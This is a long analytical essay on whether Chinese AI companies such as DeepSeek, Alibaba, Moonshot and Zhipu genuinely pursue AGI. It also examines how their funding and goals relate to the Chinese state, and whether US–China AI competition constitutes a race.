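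Moonshot and Zhipu have spent other people's money training large models, though both could have sold applications without training their own. Open-weight models from Alibaba and DeepSeek are free to download, and a company can adapt one for far less than it costs to train a rival. Gordon notes that Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi in building its coding agent. Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI switched to building on other companies' models in early 2025.

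Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.7 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4, and was then the largest open-weight language model available. Two months earlier, Moonshot had raised $2 billion, about ten times the roughly $200 million a year it was earning from customers. Parameter count doesn't directly measure spending, and some of the money will go on running models for paying users. But a company of that size would not normally take on the most expensive part of the business, training very large models, if it only wanted to sell a coding assistant.

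Zhipu set aside most of the proceeds of its Hong Kong listing, about HK$3 billion, for research on large models. Having told investors this, it can't quietly spend the money on something else. But research on large models includes work on a more reliable customer-service model as well as steps towards AGI, and a company that sells models would naturally spend money on them whether or not it was pursuing AGI.

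Companies may also train their own models for the commercial reason Wu gives, that a distinctive model keeps users from leaving. Someone who agreed with him might train a very large model without ever thinking about AGI. This explanation fits Alibaba, which has many users to keep, better than it fits Moonshot in 2023, which had none.

Anthropic has accused all four companies, along with MiniMax, of "illicit" distillation of its models. If this is true, some of their progress came from copying, which is much cheaper than research. Their models would then have cost less to build than it appears, and that cost would be weaker evidence that they are pursuing AGI. It would not show that they don't want AGI, since a laboratory short of chips could reasonably copy what others have already worked out and save its own experiments for the rest.

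### Takeaways, phones and cheap tokens

Some of what the companies do has no obvious connection with AGI. Food delivery is the most awkward example for Wu, who called AGI Alibaba's primary objective in February 2025. Over the following financial year, Alibaba's free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) went from an inflow of 73.9 billion yuan to an outflow of 46.6 billion. Alibaba (2026) attributed the change mainly to quick commerce (the rapid delivery of meals and groceries) and cloud infrastructure, in that order. Alibaba spent part of the quick-commerce money on subsidies to win customers from rivals.

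This is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "primary objective". Alibaba might reply that the money it spent on discounted meals was not taken from AI, since it could not have bought unlimited chips. Its online shops also generate much of the profit that pays for its AI. Both points are fair, but they imply that AGI is one important aim of a large company rather than the purpose of everything it does.

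Alibaba's AI business is mostly commercial. Its cloud and computing division took in 61 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026, up 53% on a year earlier, of which 饶 attributes 17.9 billion to AI products. On the day of Wu's "machine intelligence" speech, the company launched models and agents for smartphone assistants, with the phone maker Honor as its first partner, according to *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones* (Zhang, 2026). The article also says that 250 million people have tried shopping with AI through Alibaba's Qwen app.

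The smaller companies are selling commercial products too. Moonshot promoted K3 as a coding model, and DeepSeek was reportedly working on a coding tool. They also compete hard on price. In July 2026, a million tokens of output from Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost $4.40, five times DeepSeek's price but less than a third of the $15 Moonshot charged for K3.

Each of these products can also be a step towards AGI. Coding tools speed up a laboratory's own research, agents on phones learn to use software, and Alibaba says that user feedback helps it improve its models. Yang had argued in 2024 that a laboratory needs users for this reason. But if a takeaway app counts as progress towards AGI because it produces data, no product could count as evidence against a company's claim to be pursuing AGI.

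Giving up frontier models altogether, as 01.AI did, would clearly contradict a stated goal of AGI, but none of the four companies has done that. Alibaba's division for AI laboratories and applications lost 13.9 billion yuan on revenue of 3.3 billion in the June quarter, and 10.5 billion on revenue of 4.4 billion in the next. The company attributed part of the losses to the cost of running the Qwen app, so research does not account for all of them. Even so, Alibaba was planning larger models than ever during this period.

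### Would American laboratories pass?

Spending alone does not measure a company's belief in AGI, whether the company is American or Chinese. By that measure, Amazon, which has large cloud and delivery businesses, would be the American company most committed to AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic would not appear in the table, because they rely heavily on other companies to pay for the data centres they use. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia pledged to invest $100 billion to help OpenAI build at least 10 gigawatts of data centres.

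The American laboratories also sell chatbots and coding tools, and talk of AGI helps them raise money, but sceptics seldom take this as proof that OpenAI has no interest in AGI. In July 2026 Anthropic was giving up sales by limiting its most capable model, Mythos 5, to a small number of organisations because of its hacking ability. This is good evidence that Anthropic takes the dangers of its models seriously, but restricting access would make sense for any sufficiently good hacking tool, whether or not AGI came next.

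The best evidence that OpenAI is sincere about AGI comes from its early years, as it does for DeepSeek. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with nothing to sell, years before talking about AGI helped attract investors. Alibaba has no comparable period. It is more like Microsoft or Amazon, an established company with a cloud business, and its spending on AI would make sense with or without AGI.

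## Whether the companies' goals are separate from the state's

Chinese founders can be sincere about AGI even if their government wants something else. ChinaTalk reached roughly this conclusion at the end of its staged debate in early 2025, calling Chinese AI a "patchwork" in which founders such as Liang Wenfeng and Yang Zhilin dream of AGI, policymakers put practical results first and investors waver. A year later, Chan described the same split as a puzzle in his newsletter, High Capacity. He wrote that officials in Beijing and Washington see similar stakes in quantum computing, fusion and space, but that on AGI Chinese officials sounded different from both their American counterparts and China's own technology leaders.

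This position is consistent with both the founders' statements about AGI and the five-year plan's omissions. But official views are more mixed than Chan implies. He cites a 2023 People's Daily article to show that officials meant "general-purpose AI", yet the passage he translates says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can generalise as people do. He also mentions a January 2026 report in which a think tank under the industry ministry discusses AGI explicitly. Some people in official circles evidently mean the same thing by AGI as the founders do, even if the leadership has not made it a priority.

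If the goals are separate, the state can relate to a company's goal in several ways. A state that shares the goal pays for AGI itself and gives up other things to get it. A state that tolerates the goal lets the company pursue it with money from elsewhere. A state can also use the company, backing it to get something it produces while pursuing the goal. The province that pays the hypothetical Ms Lin for hospital software is using her company in this sense. These relations are hard to tell apart while the company and the state are both getting what they want. They are easier to distinguish from the terms on which the state invests and from cases where a company wants something that officials don't.

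### DeepSeek's first outside money

High-Flyer funded DeepSeek until 2026, so the state had no financial leverage over it. When DeepSeek began looking for investors that April, there was speculation that the state's semiconductor investment fund, known as the "Big Fund", would lead the round. Jiang and Chen report that Liang led it himself, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money.

DeepSeek's funding round closed in June at a little over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). According to a report by The Information, summarised in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026), Tencent invested 10 billion yuan, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and JD.com, NetEase and the investment firm IDG Capital 3 billion each. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, invested 1 billion. Estimates of DeepSeek's value at the time range from about 338 billion to 400 billion yuan. Dina (2026),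 in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, calls the deal "a carefully managed crack" in a door that had been shut to outsiders.

Most of DeepSeek's investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and the partnership holds the shares. They get financial information and a first chance to invest in later rounds, but no votes, and they can't sell for five years. Liang's team also insisted on knowing who backed each investing fund.

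The national AI fund was the only investor that bought its shares directly, with the right to vote them and to sell them at any time. Tencent, which paid ten times as much, got fewer rights.

The fund does have a privilege, but its stake is tiny. At a valuation of 338 billion yuan, 1 billion buys about 0.3% of the company, and 陈 mentions no veto or other special power attached to it. According to the commentary *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), Liang has 84.29% of the shares and all of the votes, though its publisher, 虎嗅网, cautions that DeepSeek had not confirmed the terms. Liang can't have all of the votes if the fund votes too, but he would still have nearly all of them.

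Some state investors have rules against putting public money into a structure of this kind. One stayed out of DeepSeek's second round for that reason, according to STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026). A similar rule may also explain the exception. The national fund may have asked for direct shares to comply with it, and the votes would have come with those shares.

### The leak and the October round

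DeepSeek started raising money again in mid-July, at a valuation of about 480 billion yuan before the new investment. Liang paused the round when the transcript of his May meeting with investors leaked. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, the remarks that went viral were about China's dependence on Nvidia and its lag behind the United States.

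李 and 温 (2026) report in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institutional investor in DeepSeek told National Business Daily the transcript was genuine. That makes it more trustworthy, though 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, could not find the recording or any confirmation from DeepSeek. In the published text, Liang says that a full turn to commerce is a very long way off, and that anyone who had come to him with a commercial roadmap in the previous three years would have been wasting time.

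State investors joined DeepSeek's funding round in large numbers, even though its founder had said in leaked remarks that Chinese AI runs on American chips. DeepSeek set up a new partnership in August and raised its target twice. *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that analysts expected a stock-market listing to follow soon. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (Yicai, 2026) gives the final total as 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) and the company's value after the round as about 615.5 billion yuan. That implies a value of about 510 billion yuan before the new money, so the leak did not lower the price.

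The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes DeepSeek's backers as prominent Chinese technology investors and some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. State investors supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in June, according to a Chinese summary of that report, 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

Corporate filings from November can be used to check that share. They list 31 new investors in the partnership and show that Tencent holds 9.57%, for which it reportedly paid 10 billion yuan. At that price, the whole partnership represents about 104.5 billion yuan, and the other percentages can be converted to yuan in the same way.

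| State-linked investor | Share of the partnership | Approximate sum (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| Fund linked to China Life, an insurer | 4.78% | 5.0 |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| CICC, an investment bank (two entities) | 1.91% | 2.0 |
| Fund linked to SMIC, a chipmaker | 1.60% | 1.7 |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | not listed | 1.0 (reported) |
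| Total | | 28.7 |

The total is 27% of the round, as reported. The national AI fund is not in the partnership, and its 1 billion yuan is almost exactly the difference between 104.5 billion and 105.5 billion, so it probably bought its shares directly again.

Together these institutions own about 5% of DeepSeek. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that investors in the second partnership have no votes either, China Mobile and private funds alike. Liang owns 99% of the firm that manages both partnerships. STAR Market Daily adds that DeepSeek screened its investors and turned at least one away. Some tried to negotiate better conditions but were nearly always told there was no room to do so.

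Liang seems to care most about who decides what DeepSeek works on. Large state companies either accepted his terms on this or stayed out, so it is hard to call this a state takeover.

### What the state investors were buying

Investors can have reasons to back a Chinese AI company that don't require a belief in AGI. China Mobile and China Telecom, for example, sell cloud services to businesses, and a good Chinese model makes those services easier to sell. STAR Market Daily reports that most industrial investors hoped to work with DeepSeek on applications, while purely financial investors looked at the likely return. Many investors also wanted to support Chinese large models.

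But these investors almost certainly knew Liang's priorities, which were available online in China in July. They invested in a laboratory whose founder regards business customers as a by-product. They may have thought the business from those customers justified the price, or that Liang would become more commercial once he ran a listed company.

Most of the money appears to be for research and the chips used for it. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), citing another Chinese newspaper, lists model training, computing and recruitment as the purposes of the round. It also mentions earlier reports that DeepSeek is building a large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. So state money is now helping to fund work that Liang considers the road to AGI, whatever the investors' own goals are.

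The sums are small compared with the cost of the work. According to 智东西, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose during the four months of the round from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. At 19 million yuan per server, the national AI fund's second billion would buy about 420 chips. All the state money in the round would buy about 12,000, if DeepSeek could find that many and spent the money on nothing else. A government that wanted DeepSeek to reach AGI quickly could do much more, such as giving it first claim on Huawei's production instead of the small allocation Liang had described to investors.

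DeepSeek's planned listing could give officials more influence than their shares do. Yicai reports that the company is said to have hired CITIC Securities, one of its new state-backed investors, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, with an application by the end of 2026 and trading in 2027. Companies need regulators' approval to list there, so until the listing is approved, Liang has much more reason to heed regulators than shareholders without votes.

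### Zhipu and the trillion yuan

Zhipu took state money earlier than DeepSeek did. Several state-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025, two months after the United States put the company on its Entity List. ChinaTalk describes the sums as on the same order as earlier investments in the company, which included $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent.

Zhipu openly gave AGI as the reason it was founded, so the funds must have known about that goal. They also had reasons to invest that had nothing to do with AGI. Zhipu sells models to Chinese businesses, and the US government had just tried to cut it off from American suppliers. A government that wants Chinese companies to have a Chinese supplier would be inclined to support Zhipu.

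The Bank of China's trillion-yuan programme, announced that January, is more clearly money for industry, since it also covers fields such as robots and biomanufacturing. The bank offers the money, about $28 billion a year, as equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing. ChinaTalk's believer makes the best case for a connection with AGI, which is that the bank's chairman gave priority to computing centres in eight national hubs, and AGI developers need such centres. But the believer admits that exactly how the bank will spend the money is uncertain.

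Lending is a poor way to bet on AGI, because interest payments don't rise if a laboratory succeeds. If the bank lends 1 billion yuan at 3% to build a data centre, it earns 30 million yuan a year whether the tenant is a laboratory on its way to superintelligence or a chain of hospitals. The laboratory is more likely to go bankrupt, so a sensible loan officer would prefer the hospitals. Shareholders, unlike lenders, would gain from the laboratory's success. To the extent that the bank lends rather than buys shares, its programme will favour companies with dependable customers over those with distant goals.

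Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, co-chaired the launch of this programme, publicly associating his company with a plan for robots and biomanufacturing as well as AI. If anything, Zhipu was adapting to the state's agenda.

### When a company wants something officials don't

The crackdown of 2020 and 2021 showed that the state would prevail in an open conflict with technology companies. After Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in October 2020, the authorities stopped the listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. They also investigated other companies, including the ride-hailing business Didi.

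None of this was about AI research, and it reveals little about what officials think of AGI. It matters here because every founder now knows what can happen. ChinaTalk's sceptic interprets Xi Jinping's February 2025 meeting with Liang and other business leaders as the end of the crackdown, on the understanding that the Party supports private companies and they support national goals. Under that bargain, a founder may talk about AGI as long as the company also supports those goals.

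Licensing, which delayed Baidu's ERNIE chatbot in 2023, is a milder and more routine form of control. The sceptic says that approval still took some companies several months. Officials were willing to slow down China's best-known AI companies to control what their chatbots told people. But licensing mainly delays products. A laboratory can keep training its next model while it waits, so licensing affects Baidu or Alibaba more than it affects a company like DeepSeek, which at one point barely wanted to maintain its chatbot.

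The companies' goals and the state's conflict most directly over chips, because every company that aims at AGI says it needs more computing power. When Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, it chose a stronger chip industry later over more computing power for AI laboratories now. Chan takes this as a sign that Beijing is not sprinting towards AGI.

A state that shared the companies' goal could still favor a domestic chip industry, reasoning that in the long run China can't reach AGI on chips that Washington may cut off at any moment. But a laboratory that is a year behind and short of chips can't wait for that industry to mature, and officials gave the industry's needs at least as much weight as the laboratory's.

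The policy also doesn't hurt all the companies equally. Alibaba owns T-Head, a chip designer, so a limit on Nvidia imports leaves the team that trains Qwen with fewer chips but protects T-Head's market. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no chip business that would benefit.

The next conflict may be over open models, if the authorities' reported talks with companies lead to limits on foreign access. Liang would find such limits difficult, since in the transcript he calls openness DeepSeek's original intention and says Zhipu's version feels forced. If DeepSeek kept publishing its best models after officials told it to stop, that would be real evidence of independence, but the other cases suggest it would comply.

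So far the state has prevailed in each of these conflicts, though DeepSeek's investors had to accept Liang's conditions. This makes sense if officials care about finance, speech and chips, and are content to leave research plans to the founders. Officials have not stopped any of the four companies from pursuing AGI, and there is no public sign that they have ordered any of them to pursue it. They also seem comfortable being seen with people who talk about AGI. Premier Li Qiang invited MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, to a meeting early in 2026, weeks after the company listed in Hong Kong. Yan has described in a podcast how MiniMax plans to reach AGI.

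### Which relation fits which company

Until 2026, the state tolerated DeepSeek's goal but did not fund it. Since October, state-owned companies have had large investments in DeepSeek and commercial reasons to want its models, so the state now uses the company as well as tolerating its goal. The national AI fund's direct shares might be the start of a closer relationship, but at present they look more like a way to monitor an important company.

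Toleration fits Alibaba best. The company pays for its own data centres and doesn't need a grant to pursue superintelligence. The state also benefits from Alibaba's cloud, which can bring AI to factories and hospitals as AI Plus requires. Eddie Wu stressed this side of the business in his speech at the government's conference in Wuzhen. Of the four companies, Alibaba has suffered most from official displeasure, so it is probably the least likely to test the limits of that toleration.

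Zhipu has the closest ties to the state. The national government is still better described as using Zhipu than as sharing its goal, because the money from state funds is consistent with wanting a reliable Chinese supplier. But the city government of Beijing, where Zhipu is based, shared some of the company's goals for at least two years. Its 2023 measures funded research on new paths to general AI as well as computing power.

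Moonshot is also based in Beijing, and the city's measures may have helped it too. But its best-known early backer is Alibaba, and there is little evidence of any direct relationship with the state. From what is known, the state tolerates Yang Zhilin's goal and has had little occasion to do more.

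## Whether aiming at AGI amounts to racing for it

A company can devote all its resources to AGI without racing anyone. In a race, competitors pursue the same goal, believe that whoever reaches it first gains a lasting advantage, and hurry because of a rival. Two drug companies working on the same disease are racing if the first to patent a treatment can shut the other out. Two charities trying to eradicate that disease may work just as hard, but they aren't racing, because neither loses anything if the other succeeds first.

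Haste is the hardest part to judge, because people in a hurry look much the same whatever their motive. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, a company that was racing it could slow down, while one that wanted AGI for its own sake would continue at much the same pace.

### What the Chinese companies expect to win

The Chinese founders don't agree on what would mark the end of a race for AGI. Wu's standard is 80% of human capabilities, Liang's is continual learning, and Zhipu has its own formula. Liang also doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment. AI that builds its own successors comes closer to a shared endpoint, since Wu, Liang and the American laboratories all describe it.

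It is harder to find anyone at these companies who expects being first to bring a lasting advantage. Wu forecast that five or six cloud platforms would survive, Yang expected AGI to become a commodity in the long run, and Liang thought a closed model gave only a temporary advantage. In All-In's *Joe Tsai on US-China Rivalry, AI’s Future, Owning the Nets/Liberty*, recorded at the American podcast's conference in September 2025, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that there was no such thing as winning the AI race and that a different model took the lead every week. He also doubted that models had the network effects that help online marketplaces dominate, where more sellers attract more buyers and vice versa.

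Tsai was replying to David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who had said that America must win because power between countries is partly zero-sum. Tsai defined winning as adopting AI faster. He took the same position with students in March 2026, calling AI "a race among companies" that shouldn't be one between countries, according to a transcript published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). He said he could understand the view that whoever developed military AI faster would have supremacy, but he wanted to confine that contest to military uses.

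Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, had good reasons to play down a race in front of Americans. Alibaba wants foreign customers, and promising to beat the United States would not help attract them. He also sounds much less interested in AGI than Wu does. He guessed that AGI was 20 years away in the same month that Wu called it inevitable, and at Stanford he warned against basing investment on "some philosophical pursuit of AGI" instead of on what customers need. His remarks make it hard to call Alibaba a clear case of racing to AGI.

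Alibaba has sped up its spending. Meyer (2025) reports in *Alibaba's chair issues 'bubble' warning about U.S. AI investments* that in March 2025 the chair, Joe Tsai, was "astounded" by American investment in data centres and thought a bubble might be forming. In October 2026 he told an audience in Turin that Alibaba had doubled its capital spending on computing infrastructure every year for three years, according to Constantin (2026) in *Joe Tsai*. But he also valued the market for knowledge workers' productivity at about $50 trillion, which would be reason enough to hurry even without American competition.

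Liang would probably keep pursuing AGI even if he had no American rivals, judging by his reasons for starting, which were curiosity and the difficulty of the problem. But he does want to narrow the gap with the United States, so some of DeepSeek's urgency may come from having rivals to catch up with.

### What the American laboratories say

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made nearly the whole argument for a race in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He wrote that AI smarter than almost all people might arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to build. If China could not get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He thought they might turn that temporary lead into a durable one, because AI can help build better AI.

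Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named China and Russia as rivals in *Who will control the future of AI?*, a July 2024 Washington Post article. He warned that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would make companies hand over users' data, and would develop new cyberweapons and new ways to spy on their citizens. In his account, the winner gains a great deal of power, but unlike Amodei, he didn't explain why the lead would last.

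In their best-known statements, Wu, Liang, Yang and Tang have not said that an American lead would be permanent, or that China must reach AGI first to avoid domination or to dominate others. The nearest Chinese equivalent is Gao Wen's remark about having more say internationally, but Gao runs a research laboratory, not one of the companies, and influence is a much more modest goal than dominance.

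Public silence on this point is only moderate evidence. A Chinese founder who privately agreed with Amodei would have good reason to keep quiet, because saying so would invite more American sanctions. Liang's remarks to investors are useful here because he apparently did not expect the public to read them. Even there, he spoke of catching up and thought overtaking the Americans in every area was unrealistic.

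The American laboratories are no longer simply racing either. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the leading laboratories to slow down, but he still warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The two positions are consistent if a country that is safely ahead has time to be careful.

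### The answer to the call for a slowdown

Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay within hours of its publication on 12 September, and Altman said that OpenAI would take similar steps. The second part of the essay concerned Chinese companies more directly. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in it Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres in other countries.

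Much of the published Chinese reply came from officials, state media and academics. A foreign ministry spokesman warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, pointed out that Anthropic had committed to spending more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years while asking others to slow down. It also quoted Zhang Xiaorong, director of a technology institute in Beijing, as saying the leaders wanted to turn short-term technical leads into "lasting institutional barriers".

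Zhang's accusation conflicts with Amodei's theory that a technical lead grows by itself, because leaders with such an advantage wouldn't need rules to preserve it. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), also in Global Times, cites Chinese experts who object to treating technological progress as winner-takes-all. State media would print this objection whatever Chinese companies believed, but it matches what Liang and Tsai have said.

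*Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate* (Jing, 2026) describes the companies as pressing ahead with open-source tools and large-scale deployment. Ten days after Amodei's essay, Alibaba presented a new chip, the Zhenwu V900, and its plans for much larger models at its annual conference. Wu claimed that the chip was three times as fast as the company's previous one, according to the Associated Press report *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'* (Chan, 2026). The timing is poor evidence of defiance, because Alibaba holds the conference every year and must have begun designing the chip long before the essay appeared.

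Senior Chinese advisers rejected the slowdown more explicitly at a forum in Hong Kong, more than two months after Amodei's September essay. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes Gao Wen as saying "Development is paramount". Gao would restrict only systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation.

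A company can refuse to slow down without racing. Someone who sees AI as similar to aviation has no reason to stop developing it or to expect the first developer to stay ahead forever. In Kanchwala's account, neither Gao nor Gong argues that China must keep going to get there first. American politicians did make that argument about their own country. Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins", and Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports House Speaker Mike Johnson saying that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

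A Chinese company that did believe in a decisive lead might have liked part of Amodei's proposal, because the proposal would have slowed the leading companies. But the Chinese company would also have lost access to chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's computing power.

### Giving models away

Publishing a model's weights is odd for a company that plans to win through a secret lead, because anyone can then use the model, including competitors. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Gordon. Saving an American laboratory even a week of work would be foolish if Moonshot thought that a few months' advantage would decide which country dominated the next century.

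A company that regularly publishes its model weights can't keep any large advantage for long. It can still have a secret lead, because it can publish this month's model while keeping the next one to itself. Outsiders also can't learn from the weights about the failed experiments that taught the developers what to avoid.

Open release can also be read as a follower's way of gaining ground. A laboratory in second place gives the leader little by publishing a weaker model, and it gains users, outside developers who improve the model, and a reputation that attracts researchers. Open release can also hurt the leader. Jeffrey Wu argues in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?* (2026) that cheap, good-enough Chinese models are thinning the profit margins of the best American ones. If Anthropic had to cut the price of a million tokens from $50 to $25 to keep its customers, it would have less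 money for training the next model.

The follower may also gain political protection by releasing its models openly, because fewer American companies would defend a closed Chinese model. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the site's spring 2026 report, more than American ones. When reports appeared that Washington might restrict Chinese models, nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies objected, according to Global Times.

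A company that is open on principle would keep publishing after it catches up, while a follower using openness as a tactic would stop. Alibaba's launch of Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 fits the tactical reading. The company didn't release the model's weights and claimed that it performed as well as models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

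Keeping Qwen4-Max closed is not strong evidence that Alibaba has begun to race. Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, when it was further behind. Wu's commercial argument, that customers leave when competitors can build on the same model, explains the decision without any reference to AGI. Alibaba was also selling access to Qwen4-Max rather than reserving it to speed up its own research. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than two weeks after releasing the model, so getting close to the frontier has not led every Chinese company to close its models.

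### When a small lead can grow

Self-improvement is the best reason for a company to hurry. Suppose that each new generation of models takes a fifth less time to develop than the last, starting from 12 months, and that one laboratory follows another on the same schedule six months later. The follower starts half a generation behind. After six generations, which take a little under four years, a new one arrives about every three months, so a six-month delay puts the follower about two generations behind. Its models are then much further behind the leader's in capability, even though it has kept to the same schedule.

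A follower with fewer chips would take longer over each generation, so the six-month lead would grow. But if the follower could copy each new model within three months, the lead could never exceed three months. A small lead therefore grows only if the leader improves faster than others can learn from it.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds, in a ChinaTalk essay on self-improvement, that American laboratories mostly expect AI to speed up its own development by writing code and doing research. On that theory, whoever starts the process first wins. Amodei predicted in January 2026 that AI could do most of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, and Altman was aiming for fully automated development of the next model in 2028.

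The Chinese version of AGI that Qian describes depends on AI acting in the physical world, as in Zhang Peng's idea of an AI with hands and feet. This gives less reason to hurry, because experiments with robots take much longer than experiments in software. The approach would also favour a country with many factories over one with many chips.

Qian suspects that the chip shortage helped shape the theory. A laboratory that can't get enough computing power has an incentive to prefer a route to AGI that depends less on it. If Qian is right, the theory might change as the supply improves, and Chinese companies would then have the same reason to hurry as American ones. In the leaked transcript, Liang leaves robots until last and plans to use AI to build its successors, which suggests that he has already moved towards the American view.

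Two other Chinese developers have reported similar work without using the term "recursive self-improvement". The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, said in September 2025 that its system fed records of agents using tools directly back into training and had discovered more than 100 new network architectures in two days. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. As Qian points out, a company benefits from automating its own programming whatever it believes about AGI.

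A company that lets AI write its code doesn't necessarily believe that falling six months behind is dangerous. It might do this to save on salaries, see its research speed up, and only then conclude that such a delay is more dangerous than it had thought. This is a guess about the future, but it doesn't require any Chinese company to adopt a new goal.

### The gap in late 2026

In July 2026, Moonshot's K3 performed close to Anthropic's Fable 5. Gordon reports that analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model that strong until early 2027. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was about six months behind.

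In October, shortly before K3.1 Pro came out, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. Neither estimate covers Qwen4-Max, whose weights are closed, so the best Chinese models might be closer than estimated. But American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, and comparisons of public models leave these out. The unreleased models would matter most if a laboratory's own AI were speeding up its research.

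Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind and that he hoped to reduce this to between three and six. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot was already within that range. The two estimates cover different companies and use different methods, so they don't show how fast the gap is closing. But they make it hard to argue that leads in AI have so far been growing too large to close, even though American laboratories have been using AI in their research.

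A small gap could make racing more tempting, because a company three months behind might think that a single good idea would put it in front. A company three years behind can't expect to come first and may as well concentrate on its customers.

### A race that no government chose

Competition between companies can produce much of the behaviour of a race even if no government decides to race. Suppose Ms Lin, the hypothetical founder in Chengdu who expected several companies to sell AGI, releases a good model because a competitor in Hangzhou has just done so. An American laboratory cites her model when asking for fewer restrictions, and gets them. The laboratory's next model is much better, and Ms Lin's investors ask why hers is falling behind. She cuts two months of safety testing, even though nobody in this example wants to dominate anyone.

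When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", as Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*. Unlike Sputnik, which the Soviet government launched, R1 was paid for by a hedge fund. Gordon thought that K3 might lead Washington to loosen its controls on American companies so that they could stay ahead, or encourage those who wanted to cripple China's AI industry.

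The Chinese government could also adopt the companies' goals. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and describes a bottom-up movement in which scientists present AGI research as a contribution to AI Plus. One of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo at its study session in April 2025. He thinks AGI would have to sense, act on and adjust to its physical and social surroundings as well as process data. The official summary of the session was about applications, so his ideas had little visible effect that day, but Qian sees traces of such thinking in the Five-Year Plan.

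The US government has so far drawn little distinction between a Chinese company's goals and the state's. The chip controls that Amodei wants to keep would apply to the whole country whether or not Xi Jinping cared about AGI. This is understandable, because the Chinese government could take over a successful laboratory or direct its work. Liang's ownership of the servers would do little to reassure American officials who believed in a decisive lead.

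The difference should matter more in negotiations, though neither government has tested this inference. A state that had made AGI a national priority would give up a great deal by agreeing to limits. Beijing would give up much less if it only tolerates the companies' pursuit of AGI, and it has shown since 2020 that it can make technology companies obey. American officials can also download and test open Chinese models, which they could not do with a secret state programme.
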